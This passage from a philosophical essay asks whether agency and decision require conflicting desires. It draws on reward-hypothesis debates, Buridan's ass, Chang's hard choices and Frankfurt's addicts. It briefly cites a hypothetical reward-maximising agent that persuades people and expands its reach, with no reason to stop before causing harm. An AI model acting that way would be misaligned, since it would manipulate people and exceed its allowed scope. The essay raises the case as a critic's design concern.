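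### Whether one number is enough

The same question comes up in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of one reward signal. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the different claim that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and later chess. In Go its reward was zero until the end of the game, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. From this reward alone it learned new openings and learned to play safe when ahead.

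In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that intelligent agents usually face several conflicting objectives, which a single number often can't represent adequately. Yet they grant that a program playing a board game such as Go may have a single, clearly defined objective. So the chess example doesn't depend on whether a single numerical reward is enough for intelligent agents in general.

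Their first objection is that sometimes no weights will select the option an owner wants. Suppose the delivery robot has a third route, by lift, that scores 6 for speed and 6 for charge. The lift's weighted score is 6 whatever the weights. The ramp gets more than 6 if speed counts for over half, and the corridor gets more than 6 if speed counts for less than two thirds, so at least one of them always beats the lift. But an owner who wanted the robot's weaker score to be as high as possible would choose the lift, because the weaker scores are 3 for the ramp, 5 for the corridor and 6 for the lift. This is a limit of weighted sums, though. The lower of the two scores is also a single number, and ranking the routes by it would select the lift.

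Strict priorities are harder to handle. Suppose the owner wants safety first and considers speed only when two routes are equally safe. No gain in speed could then make up for even the smallest loss of safety. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a single number cannot represent such orderings, which are called lexicographic. Lexicographic orderings break the continuity axiom, because the owner would reject any gamble that added even a tiny risk of an accident to a safe route. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) offers an axiomatic framework for goals ordered this way.

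Bowling and colleagues tried to settle the matter by stating exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They added a fifth axiom about time to the original four. It requires that when the same event comes before two possible futures, it shrinks the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, or leaves it unchanged. If all five axioms hold, the value of an event *t* followed by a future *h* is

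*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) × *u*(*h*),

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the event and *γ*(*t*) is the factor, between 0 and 1. The result also runs the other way, so preferences that break any of the axioms do not fit a reward of this kind.

Whether a goal can be expressed as a single reward depends little on how many desires it involves. Bowling and colleagues describe an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. One reward can express its goal as long as its trade-offs respect the axioms. But a reward that depends only on the latest step cannot express the goal of a robot that only has to turn opposite ways at two junctions. Going right at the second junction must earn more than going left if the robot went left at the first, and less if it went right. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that such rewards cannot express some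 tasks, and this robot illustrates one kind. The problem disappears if the robot's current state includes a record of its first turn.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025), a response from biology, argues that having many drives doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a fixed rule can merge them into one number. It argues that the difficulty comes from drives that work as limits. An animal that overheats dies, so it has to keep its temperature within bounds and can't simply trade warmth against food.

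The three chess moves show why limits cause problems. Suppose the program will face the same choice in a thousand games, and its owner wants as many wins as possible but an expected loss rate of no more than 25 per cent. Always playing B would exceed that limit, losing 35 per cent of the games. Always playing A would win 50 per cent and lose 20. The best plan is to play B in a third of the games, chosen at random, and A in the rest, which wins about 53 per cent and loses 25. A program that maximises an expected score could not do better by mixing, because the mixture's score lies between the scores of A and B. The owner's preferences also break the independence axiom. She prefers always playing C to always playing B, since B exceeds the limit. But she prefers an even mixture of B and C to C alone, because the mixture wins 45 per cent of the games and loses only 20.

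Whichever side is right in this dispute, the conflict thesis doesn't follow. Even if some agents need several numbers to express what they want, an agent with one number might still be able to decide. And if one number is always enough, that number may combine desires that conflict.

The critics' arguments better support the design reading. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects and, to get more, learns to use tools, persuade people and perhaps set up a company. Vamplew and colleagues find this alarming, because the reward gives the agent no reason to stop before it does harm. They would give a system separate objectives for safety and output, so that its operators could see which trade-off it had made and change it. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes a related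 complaint, that maximising reward "destroys interpretability", and proposes eliminating the reward function. These are reasons to build machines with several goals, and they assume that a machine with one goal would be quite capable of choosing what to do.

### Subgoals that compete

A defender of the strong reading can grant that the chess program has one final goal but reply that its lower-level goals still conflict. Many programs have scored positions on material, king safety and control of the centre, and a move that wins a pawn may expose the king. According to Silver and colleagues, even AlphaZero learned to balance attack against defence.

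But the pawn and the king's safety matter only as means to the program's goal. If the search finds a forced win that requires sacrificing the queen, the program does so, and the lost material no longer counts. Such subgoals are instrumental, like the hungry man's desire for the curry, and don't provide the conflict the thesis needs. AlphaZero's reward had no term for attack or defence. The program can choose among the three moves without subgoals, using only the chances of each result and a rule for scoring the results.

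The reply is stronger for a program whose programmers set the points by hand. When its search can't reach the end of the game, such a program will take a pawn for the points, much as it would if it valued pawns for their own sake. One could reasonably say that its goals conflict in those positions. But a programmer could replace the points with estimated chances of winning, and the program would still have to choose a move. So the conflict comes from one way of building the program, and the program doesn't need it in order to choose.

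A single goal can also give rise to others that an agent pursues directly. Vamplew and colleagues observe that evolution selects for reproduction, yet it has produced animals with separate rewards for food, water and company. Taste, for example, rewards an animal at once for nutrients that will benefit it only later. The researchers suggest that a learning program might build internal rewards in the same way. A chess program that came to value pawns for their own sake would have a second goal, which could conflict with its first. But the earlier version of the program would still have chosen its moves with only one goal.

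### Calculation and decision

The more common reply is that the program only calculates, because its goal, estimates and rule determine the answer, and working out that answer isn't deciding. This reply applies Buchanan's complaint about the mechanical chooser to an actual machine.

Suppose a woman playing a single game for her team cares about nothing that afternoon except the team's result, and has the program's estimates for the same three moves. She thinks for ten minutes and plays A. If working out the best means to a fixed end is only calculation, then she made no decision, and neither did the patient who chose the operation. Few people would accept that. A defender who does accept it is using "decide" in a narrower sense than usual, so he can no longer rely on step 1 of the original argument, that to decide is to settle between options.

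He might instead say that the woman decides because she is conscious, or because the goal is her own, and that the program lacks these things. He may be right, and whether a designed system's goal can be its own is a separate dispute. But then conflict is not what distinguishes deciding from calculating. The delivery robot has two conflicting goals, and it gets its answer by multiplying and adding, just as the chess program does. If the chess program only calculates, so does the robot, even though its goals conflict.

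List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives an account of choice that doesn't mention conflict. On his view, an agent has free will if it satisfies three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has different courses of action open to it.
3. Causal control: its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

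List counts a ranking of outcomes, or an assignment of utilities to them, as a desire, so a single scoring rule could in principle qualify. To decide whether a system meets the conditions, he asks whether they belong to the best explanation of its behaviour. Running a deterministic algorithm doesn't stop a system from meeting them, because a system whose smallest parts have only one possible next state may still have several possible actions when described as an agent. Being predictable doesn't stop it either. Like Sugden with his coffee, List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants and considers the choice his own, and he doesn't mention any desire for wine.

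List does not credit a simple chess computer with free will. One can describe it as considering every legal move and choosing the one that best serves its objective, or as passing from each position to the next by a fixed function, with no mention of choice. He thinks the second description explains the computer equally well and is in some ways simpler, so talk of choice adds nothing. Explaining what human beings do, however, often requires such talk.

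This gives the calculation reply some support, but only if the second description really is simpler. No one could write out in full a strong program's function from positions to moves, and the obvious short definition is that it picks the move with the highest expected score. List acknowledges in a footnote that a definition which refers to the objective may not have eliminated choice. He also allows that when a system is too complex to explain in practice without goals, the case for calling it a choice-making agent may be as good as it is for people. By that standard, a program like AlphaZero has a better claim to be such an agent than the simple computer he describes, even if both have only one goal. Giving the simple computer a second goal, such as finishing the game quickly, would not change his verdict as long as a fixed function still explained its moves equally well.

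## Two bales of hay and two careers

A chess program sometimes finds two moves with the same expected score. Its goal gives it no reason to prefer either, but it still has to play something. Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with a hungry donkey that stands halfway between two identical bales of hay. The donkey has no reason to prefer either bale, so in the story it stays where it is and starves. In another version, the donkey is as thirsty as it is hungry and stands between a bale of hay and a pail of water.

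Only the donkey with the hay and the water has conflicting desires. The donkey between the bales wants only hay, and either bale would satisfy it completely. It still has to settle which way to walk or starve, even though the strong reading implies that it has nothing to decide.

Both donkeys are stuck because they face a tie, a choice in which the options are exactly equally good by the agent's own standards. A tie can arise from one desire or from two. If the donkey with two desires became slightly thirstier, it would go to the pail, even though its desires would still conflict because it can't walk both ways at once. So conflict doesn't explain why that donkey is stuck.

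### Where the story comes from

People call the animal Buridan's ass, after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, although he never wrote about it. He held that people always choose what they judge to be the greater good, unless ignorance or some obstacle prevents them. He thought that when two courses seem equally good, the will cannot decide between them, only put off judgement until circumstances change. Later writers used the donkey to mock this view.

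The version with two desires is much older. In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle imagined a man, as hungry as he was thirsty, who starved between food and drink. He was ridiculing the idea that the Earth stays still because the forces on it are equal in every direction, so his example was about physical balance, not choice. The Persian scholar al-Ghazali made it a question about the will, using an example with only one desire. A man longs for two similar dates but can take only one. Al-Ghazali was sure that the man would take one, because he has a quality whose nature is to tell similar things apart. Averroes replied in the twelfth century that the man prefers having a date to having none, but has no preference between the two.

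Spinoza accepted that a person in a perfect balance of hunger and thirst would die, and said he did not know whether to consider such a person a man or an ass. Leibniz denied that such a balance could occur. He argued in the *Theodicy* that no plane through the middle of the donkey would divide the universe into two matching halves, so something always tips the balance, even if the donkey doesn't notice it. But a faint smell from the left-hand bale could tip the balance without giving the donkey a second desire.

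### Picking and choosing

In 1977, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser introduced terms for Averroes's kind of answer. By their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and pick when they are indifferent and simply take something. In Ullmann-Margalit's example, a guest may take only one sweet from a bowl of seemingly identical ones. He prefers one sweet to none, so he picks one, much as shoppers pick one of many identical tins of soup from a shelf.

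*The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from a formal lottery, such as a coin toss, and describes it as falling back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. The guest's hand may simply go to the nearest sweet. A programmer can similarly have a chess program play the first of the tied moves on its list, or she can have it generate a random number. If two moves each have an expected score of 0.65, every method of picking between them has the same expected score.

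Saying that picking isn't deciding doesn't help the strong reading. The donkey between two bales would then decide nothing even if it walked to one of them, but neither would the donkey between hay and water, since its options are also tied. Its conflicting desires would make no difference. The distinction also counts against the strong reading in ordinary cases. The woman who cared only about her team's result at chess had one desire, yet she played the move she preferred, so she chose it by Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's definition.

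### How long a tie can last

No rule such as "if in doubt, go left" is certain to make the donkey choose in time. Lamport (2012), a computer scientist, showed why in *Buridan’s Principle*, which he originally wrote in 1984. He puts one bale at 0 and the other at 1, and calls the donkey's starting point *x*. Let *A*ₜ(*x*) be the donkey's position *t* seconds later. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1.

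His one important assumption is continuity, which here means that a small enough change in where the donkey starts makes only a small change in where it is at time *t*. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 has to pass through the values in between, so for some starting points the donkey is still between the bales after *t* seconds. This holds for any *t*, including one long enough for the donkey to starve. In general, a continuous mechanism that chooses between separate options based on a continuously varying input cannot guarantee a decision within a fixed time.

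Suppose the bales are eight metres apart and an off-centre donkey doubles its distance from the midpoint every second. If it starts one millimetre off centre, it reaches a bale after about 12 seconds. If it starts a millionth of a millimetre off centre, it takes about 32 seconds. Each halving of the initial distance adds only one second, so a donkey would starve only if it started far closer to the midpoint than even a millionth of a millimetre. Lamport gives essentially this explanation for why we don't see donkeys starve between bales. He is more worried about a driver deciding whether to cross a railway line ahead of a train, because a few seconds of indecision could kill her.

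The rule of going left when in doubt fails because the donkey must first decide whether it is in doubt, and from some starting points it remains undecided about that. Random jolts don't remove the problem either. They make it practically impossible to hold a donkey at the balance point on purpose, but they can also push a donkey back towards that point when it was about to leave.

Computers have the same problem. Between instructions, a computer checks whether another device has sent it a signal. 0 volts might mean "no" and 5 volts "yes". If the computer checks while the voltage is changing, it may find 2.5 volts, which some of its circuits will treat as "no" and others as "yes". It hardly matters whether the computer responds now or one instruction later, as long as it settles on an answer. Engineers deal with this by giving the circuit slightly more time, because the chance that it remains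 undecided falls exponentially with time. A chess program that compares two stored numbers avoids the problem, since the stored values don't vary continuously.

Lamport admits that no experiment could show that a decision takes an unlimited time, or that nature is perfectly continuous. In practice, the lesson is that a decision may occasionally take far longer than usual. In a note on *Buridan’s Principle*, he recalls a psychologist whose formula implied that people would take infinitely long to choose between exactly equal options. The formula fitted the data, but the psychologist drew a curve that levelled off and never mentioned the infinity.

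Lamport's proof doesn't mention desires, so it applies to a donkey with one desire, a donkey with two, and a circuit that presumably has none. Being stuck between options is therefore even weaker evidence of conflicting desires than it seemed in the diving platform example.

### Why two careers are not two bales

Someone who finds that two options are exactly equal can pick either one. In *Difficult Choices*, Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argued that under rational choice theory no choice is difficult in principle, because the agent only has to maximise some value, and the most that can be hard is the calculation. But people agonise over some choices even when they know a good deal about the options.

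In *Hard Choices* (2017), Ruth Chang discusses a person who could become a philosopher or a lawyer. Each career is better in some respects, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Chang has a test for whether such options are tied. If they are, a small improvement to one should make it the better option.

Suppose job A scores 8 for pay and 4 for interest, and job B scores 4 for pay and 8 for interest. A pay rise turns A into A+, which scores 8.5 and 4. Suppose also that one job is better than another only if it scores higher on one measure and no lower on the other. Then A+ is better than A, but neither A nor A+ is better or worse than B. A and B therefore can't be tied, because if they were, A+ would be better than B. The two bales, by contrast, are tied, so if a farmer adds a handful of hay to one, the donkey has a reason to choose it.

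A choice is hard in this sense when neither option is better, yet a small improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other. Chang argues that a choice can be hard in this way even when the person has all the relevant information. In Chang's example, you are choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You try both, and neither tastes better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. You are the authority on how they taste to you, so the difficulty can't come from ignorance.

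Chang also rejects the explanation that hard choices lack a common unit. Everyone can rank a slice of pie against a lifetime's achievement, although no unit measures both. She does not think the options are incomparable either, because she believes that people can choose rationally between careers and could not do so between incomparable options. She thinks such options are on a par, meaning that they really do differ in value but the difference favours neither. She compares them to two very different essays that both deserve a B.

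Other philosophers explain the same pattern by incomparability, by vagueness, or by a right answer that nobody knows. The dessert example matters more to the conflict thesis than this dispute does, because the person choosing between sorbet and pie has a single desire, for the tastier dessert, and that desire doesn't settle her choice. A defender of the thesis might split her desire into one for something refreshing and one for something comforting but, as with the soup and the curry, would need independent evidence for both.

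### A committee of utility functions

An agent that neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them has incomplete preferences. It violates the completeness axiom, which von Neumann and Morgenstern needed to represent preferences with a single utility function. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, a 2004 paper by the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, showed that if the agent satisfies the other axioms and some mild technical conditions hold, a set of utility functions represents its preferences. The agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another if and only if every function in the set gives the first lottery at least as high an expected value as the second.

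The set is like a committee that has to be unanimous. Suppose one member thinks pay should count for 45 per cent of a job's value and another thinks 55.

| Job | Pay | Interest | Value if pay counts for 45% | Value if pay counts for 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 5.80 | 6.20 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.20 | 5.80 |
| A+ | 8.5 | 4 | 6.03 | 6.48 |
| A++ | 9 | 4 | 6.25 | 6.75 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 3.20 | 2.80 |

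Both members prefer A+ to A, but they disagree about whether A or B is better, and they still disagree when A+ replaces A. A bigger pay rise would end the disagreement, since both prefer A++ to B. A single member who counted pay and interest equally would value A and B at 6 each and A+ at 6.25, so the smaller rise would be enough to break the tie.

Job C shows why the committee should compare weighted values, not raw scores. C is slightly more interesting than A but pays very badly. Each job has the higher raw score on one measure, yet both members prefer A. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes this point about Pareto optimisation, a method that keeps every option that no other option beats on all measures. It would keep both saving a city and eating a slice of cake, although nobody would find that choice hard. Wang adds that the method cannot distinguish a hard choice from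 a tie, since tied options can also be better on different measures.

An agent with incomplete preferences can make itself worse off if it accepts any swap that it doesn't consider a loss. It could give up A+ for B and then B for A, ending up in its original job without the rise. John Wentworth's essay "Why Subagents?" (2019) describes a committee that avoids this because each member can veto a swap. The member who prefers A+ to B would block the first one. The committee therefore keeps whichever of A and B it starts with.

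In a later essay, "Why Not Subagents?" (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such a committee has a motive to complete its preferences. The member who cares more about pay could concede some choices in return for deciding others, and both members might expect to gain. Enough of these bargains would give the committee a complete ranking. So a machine that starts with incomplete preferences might later complete them.

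A committee that can't agree supports the conflict thesis better than the donkey example does, because its disagreement is a residual conflict, one that remains after the agent has weighed everything. But each member is a way of weighing what the agent wants, and need not be a separate desire. The dessert choice could have the same structure, with one member giving more weight to freshness and the other to warmth, both as aspects of taste.

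### Reasons that an agent creates

When a person's reasons don't favour either career, Chang thinks that tossing a coin is right if the careers are tied but wrong if the choice is a hard one. She distinguishes reasons that the facts or a person's desires give her from reasons that the person creates by an act of will. A woman choosing between philosophy and law can commit herself to philosophy. On Chang's view, that commitment is a new reason to be a philosopher, and it may give her more reason to choose philosophy than law.

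A person can also drift, which means intentionally taking an option without committing to it. In a talk summarised in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang gave the example of someone who could spend her life with Tom, Dick or Harry. If she commits to Harry, she makes him the best person for her to spend it with, but if she drifts into living with him, he remains on a par with the others. Chang said that machines might predict such commitments but could never replicate the power to make them. She repeated the claim in an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), and also said that AI systems have to recognise hard choices if their values are to match human ones.

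It isn't clear that an act of will can create a reason. Chang raises a problem for the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that wanting a pear could make it rational to choose the pear over an incomparable banana. She asks whether the desire was already relevant to the choice. If so, Raz counts it twice, and if not, he has changed what the choice is about. One could ask the same about a commitment to philosophy. Chang can answer that the commitment adds a reason that did not exist before, so it isn't counted twice. But then she needs to explain why a person couldn't create a good reason for any option on a par with another just by backing it, however casually.

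*An internalist approach to hard choices* (2024) explains the same cases without appealing to a special power to create reasons. On this account, a choice is hard when a person's many-sided desires permit several rankings of the options, depending on how she combines them. She resolves it by adjusting how strong those desires are. The woman would become a philosopher because she came to care more about interesting work.

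### Tie-breaking as a test of agency

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, use Chang's idea to test whether machines are agents. They argue that the ability to break a tie by willing a reason is a hallmark of agency, and that current AI systems lack it. They don't claim it is the only hallmark.

Their main example of a machine is a group of neural networks that vote. One group might look at a photograph and say which animal is in it. An odd number of networks prevents ties when there are only two possible answers, but five networks might cast two votes for a dog, two for a cat and one for a raccoon. Swanepoel and Corks sort the usual remedies into four kinds:

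- Logic: if dogs were more common in the training photographs, the system answers "dog".
- Mathematics: it compares how confident the networks were, or finds the most similar photograph whose answer it already knows.
- Arbitrary rules: it follows the network with the lowest number.
- Randomness: it generates a random number for each of the tied networks and follows the highest.

Swanepoel and Corks then imagine two job applicants from similar backgrounds who both fit the post perfectly. A human manager might notice that one belongs to a debating club and will this to be her reason for hiring him. They say that in doing so she exercises her agency to the fullest. They reject arbitrary and random methods for such an important choice, and they argue that a machine using logic or mathematics still cannot make a consideration its own reason, partly because an agent needs a sense of itself and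 a drive to make sense of what it does.

Swanepoel and Corks apply an account of hard choices to ties. In *Hard Choices*, Chang says that when options are equally good, the rational response is to pick either. If the two applicants are tied, a machine that picks one at random is doing what Chang thinks a rational person may do. If a small improvement, such as an extra year's experience, would clearly make one applicant better, that suggests a tie, and drawing lots may be fairer than giving the job to a debater. If it would not, the choice may be hard, but then the manager's problem is different from the one Swanepoel and Corks describe.

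If debating is useful in the job, the manager should already have counted the debating club, and if it is irrelevant, the other applicant could reasonably complain that he lost because of it. Chang's career example avoids this complaint, because the woman's commitment mainly concerns her own life.

The photographs are also a poor test because the animal either is a dog or isn't, and no commitment by the system could change that. A radiologist whose evidence is evenly balanced can't make a tumour benign by willing a reason to believe that it is. Nobody thinks this means she lacks agency, so the same inability doesn't show that a classifier lacks it.

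### A hard limit for AI?

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, bases his argument on hard choices, without confusing them with ties. He argues that machine learning needs an objective function, which scores results with a single number. One number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. When two options are on a par, however, neither is better and they are not equally good, so he concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices.

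He also thinks a machine can't simply learn what people value by watching them choose. If Alice takes apple pie, an observer who assumes she has a utility function will infer that she likes it at least as much as sorbet. But she might find them on a par and have taken the pie anyway. Wang makes a similar point about a traveller who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. The booking looks the same whether he already preferred Lisbon, picked it, or came to prefer it by deliberating.

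Goodman's main example is a program that recommends people for jobs and has to treat men and women fairly. Suppose that 60 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men are suitable. A perfectly accurate program recommends those 60 women and 30 men, so its error rates for the two groups are equal. But if fairness requires recommending equal shares of each group, then to recommend 45 of each, the program would have to reject 15 suitable women and recommend 15 unsuitable men. Goodman holds that some definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one of them. A programmer can then build that definition into the machine. He thinks that handing the choice itself to the machine would be both impossible and unconscionable.

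People may have good reasons to keep such decisions for themselves, but that doesn't show that machines couldn't make them. The argument from a single number is weaker, because a machine can contain several utility functions and leave two options unranked when the functions disagree, as the committee does. The machine as a whole doesn't have to produce a single number, even though each function does. Training with one objective doesn't guarantee a complete ranking either, since a designer could reward a system for reporting that a choice is hard whenever its committee is split.

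Wang criticises Goodman and Chang for not saying which kinds of AI they mean and for proposing no remedy. He partly agrees with them, since he thinks agents designed to find the best option can't identify hard choices. But he suggests a remedy very like the committee, in which several reward models weigh the objectives slightly differently. When they all rank the same option first, the machine does too, and when they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. Swanepoel and Corks also describe systems with several networks, but those systems count votes and break any tie, whereas Wang would keep the disagreement as information. He presents this as a conceptual proposal and has not tested it.

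Wang thinks resolving a hard choice is harder than recognising one. A machine with the committee could always pick an option, but he argues that current agents lack the autonomy to form a preference by changing their own objectives. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) go further and argue that fully autonomous robots cannot create reasons.

### A machine that commits itself

At least part of what Chang describes would be easy to build. Suppose a machine has the two-member committee from the table and no preference between B and A+. It picks B at random, then removes the member that gave pay a weight of 55 per cent. It now values B at 6.20 and A+ at 6.03, so it would turn down a later offer of A+. It would still leave B for A++, which it values at 6.25, so its commitment isn't blind.

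This machine starts with incomplete preferences, recognises that a choice is hard, and makes a lasting commitment that affects its later choices. Chang could reply, perhaps rightly, that it has merely changed its weights after a random event and has not put itself behind anything. She would also not say that a person had committed herself if she drifted into a career and her tastes changed to suit it. On Chang's account, commitment requires the agent to stand behind the option. But adding more conflict to the machine wouldn't make it do that, since its committee was already in conflict.

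Chang's view still comes closer to the agency reading than anything said about ties. In a passage that Goodman quotes, she describes hard choices as the point at which "we come into our own as self-governing agents". If people become full agents only by resolving hard choices, then agency depends on conflict of some kind. The conflict need not be between desires, as the sorbet and the pie show. Someone who has never faced a hard choice may also still be an agent. A woman who has wanted to be a doctor since childhood, and has never seriously wanted anything else, might be able to commit herself if her reasons ever failed to settle a choice.

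## Frankfurt's two addicts

Chang distinguishes a person who commits herself to a career from one who drifts into it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew a similar distinction in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He imagined two drug addicts with the same conflict, each craving the drug and also wanting to stay off it. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain, while the other doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls the indifferent addict a wanton and denies that he is a person, because he thinks persons care about what moves them.

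### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as the desire to take a drug. Frankfurt uses "will" for the first-order desire that moves someone to act, or would when the time came.

A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats addicts believes he would understand them better if he knew what craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want the craving to be strong enough to make him take it.

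A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. The doctor does not want the craving to be his will. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to be his will, so when he takes the drug, he can say that the craving moved him against his will. The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. Frankfurt also described a third addict, who is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive his craving if it faded.

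| Addict | First-order desires | Which desire he wants to be moved by |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | to take the drug, and to abstain | the desire to abstain |
| Wanton | to take the drug, and to abstain | he doesn't care |
| Willing | to take the drug | the desire to take it |

Frankfurt allows that the wanton may deliberate about how to get the drug, so he need not be stupid. *Frankfurt's Theory* extends the term "wanton" to single acts, so that a person acts wantonly whenever a desire moves her without a second-order volition behind it. William James's dinner guest, who keeps taking nuts while he talks, might be an example.

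Suppose that the unwilling addict and the wanton both have a craving of strength 7 and a desire to abstain of strength 5. Both take the drug, but only the unwilling addict cared which desire won. Their desires conflict equally, so conflict can't be what distinguishes them. Conflicting desires are therefore not sufficient for the kind of agency Frankfurt has in mind. This doesn't refute the agency reading, which claims only that conflict is necessary.

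### Making up one's mind

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, made the stronger claim that "without reflexivity we could not make decisions at all". By reflexivity he means the ability to step back from what is going on in one's own mind and respond to it. He considers deciding, or making up one's mind, something the mind does to itself. He thinks small children and other animals can't do this and simply follow their strongest impulse. They can still behave intelligently. For example, an insect escaping a swatting hand keeps adjusting its path as the hand moves, without deliberating.

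This condition is as strict as the strong reading and would exclude an ordinary chess program, but it requires reflection rather than conflict. Although Frankfurt describes reflection as a division within the mind, the division is between a person and the desire she is observing, and she may approve of that desire. In one of his examples, someone has an idle wish to flick away a crumb and is quite willing to act on it, and nothing opposes the wish.

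Frankfurt also thinks that a single desire can leave a person with something to decide, which is whether to accept or reject it. He denies the view, held by some philosophers, that wanting to do something always gives a person at least a weak reason to do it. He imagines suddenly having an urge to kill the son he loves. On his view, he has no reason at all to do it, not even a weak one that his love outweighs, because he rejects the urge and killing his son is not among his goals.

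If this is right, step 2 of the original argument is false, because an agent can have something to settle without wanting incompatible things. A person who accepts a desire settles the matter without any conflict, even if, as a defender might reply, nobody can reject a desire without having a contrary one.

A person can also have something to decide when her desires agree. Suppose a woman wants to help a colleague and to advance her own career, and knows that helping will do both. Vogelmann (2021), in *Willing and Wanting*, argues that a person in this position can decide to act for only one of the two goals. The woman could help purely for her colleague's sake, even though she also wants the career benefit. A sceptic could say that she is flattering herself about her motives, and that would be hard to disprove. But if people can ever do what Vogelmann describes, they can make a decision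 about their own desires even when the same act would satisfy them all.

### An undivided will

In Frankfurt's later work, the ideal is to be wholehearted. A wholehearted person acts on a desire that she wants to act on, and none of her higher-order desires opposes it. Frankfurt thinks such a person has as much freedom as anyone can conceive of. She may still have conflicting first-order desires. The woman on the diving platform could be terrified and still be wholehearted, as long as she was firmly on the side of jumping.

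Wholeheartedness excludes conflict about which of one's desires to side with. Frankfurt warned in 1971 that an unresolved conflict among second-order desires could be severe enough to destroy someone as a person, either by paralysing him or by leaving his desires to move him without his taking part. Conflict at this level threatens agency, which is nearly the opposite of what the agency reading claims.

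The willing addict is a more direct counterexample. He need not have any desire to abstain, at either level, yet Frankfurt counts him as a person because he cares about which desires move him. Few people would choose him as a model of agency, since he would take the drug even if he hated it. A woman who loves her work and is glad that she does is an equally good counterexample, without the complication of addiction.

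Frankfurt's account implies that a person who had never been in conflict could be wholehearted. He calls acceptance of one's own desires the default condition and says it usually comes about without effort. He also says that even blind chance could in principle produce the harmony that a free will consists in. A defender of the agency reading could reply that wholeheartedness is an achievement, so a wholehearted person must have been in conflict earlier. Frankfurt does say that accepting oneself restores a lost unity, but he thinks self-reflection disrupted that unity, and rival desires need not have been involved.

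A weaker version of the agency reading may still be true. Helm points out in *Freedom of the Heart* that, on Frankfurt's account, a person can have a will that differs from the will she wants, whereas a wanton can't. Perhaps every agent must be capable of this sort of conflict. But an agent can have that capacity without ever being in conflict.

Several philosophers doubt that wholeheartedness is a good ideal. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* objects that the ideal makes inner conflict a defect of character, and recommends humility about a self that is "multiple and precarious".

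*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) discusses a related criticism by the philosopher David Velleman. Freud's patient known as the Rat Man both loved and hated his father. He acknowledged the love and repressed the hatred, so the two feelings never mixed and kept pulling him in opposite directions. Velleman suggested that the man's illness came from something like Frankfurt's cure for ambivalence, rather than from the ambivalence itself. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person can reject a desire while remaining fully aware of it.

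If these critics are right, people may live better with some of their conflicts unresolved, which is close to the design reading applied to people. But that wouldn't show that a person needs unresolved conflicts to be an agent.

### The agent's part in action

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), Velleman complains that nobody does anything in the standard theory of action. Desires and beliefs cause an intention, the intention causes a movement, and the person is merely the place where this happens. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. As they talk, his remarks become more and more hurtful, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had built up into a resolve to end the friendship. His desires caused his remarks, but he feels that he played no part in producing them.

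Frankfurt might say that Velleman did not want his grievances to move him. Velleman answers that people can feel just as detached from a second-order desire. He therefore looks for something in the mind that does what an agent does, which is to consider competing motives and side with one of them. It can't be a motive the person is examining, because something else must then be doing the examining. Velleman proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If a person asks whether she should act on that desire, she is asking for a reason, so the same desire prompts her question.

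Suppose the man's grievances have a strength of 6 and his wish to keep the friend has a strength of 4, but the wish provides the better reason. If his desire to act on reasons has a strength of 3 and is added to the wish, the wish prevails by 7 to 6. We might say that the man threw his weight behind the weaker motive. Velleman thinks this is true, because the desire to act on reasons plays the part of the man himself.

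This account gives only apparent support to the agency reading. It makes judging between motives the agent's characteristic job, but the desire to act on reasons would also have a role if the man had only one other motive. It could support that motive if the motive provided a good reason, and withhold support if it didn't. The conflict between the grievances and the friendship makes the agent's role easier to see, but the role doesn't depend on it.

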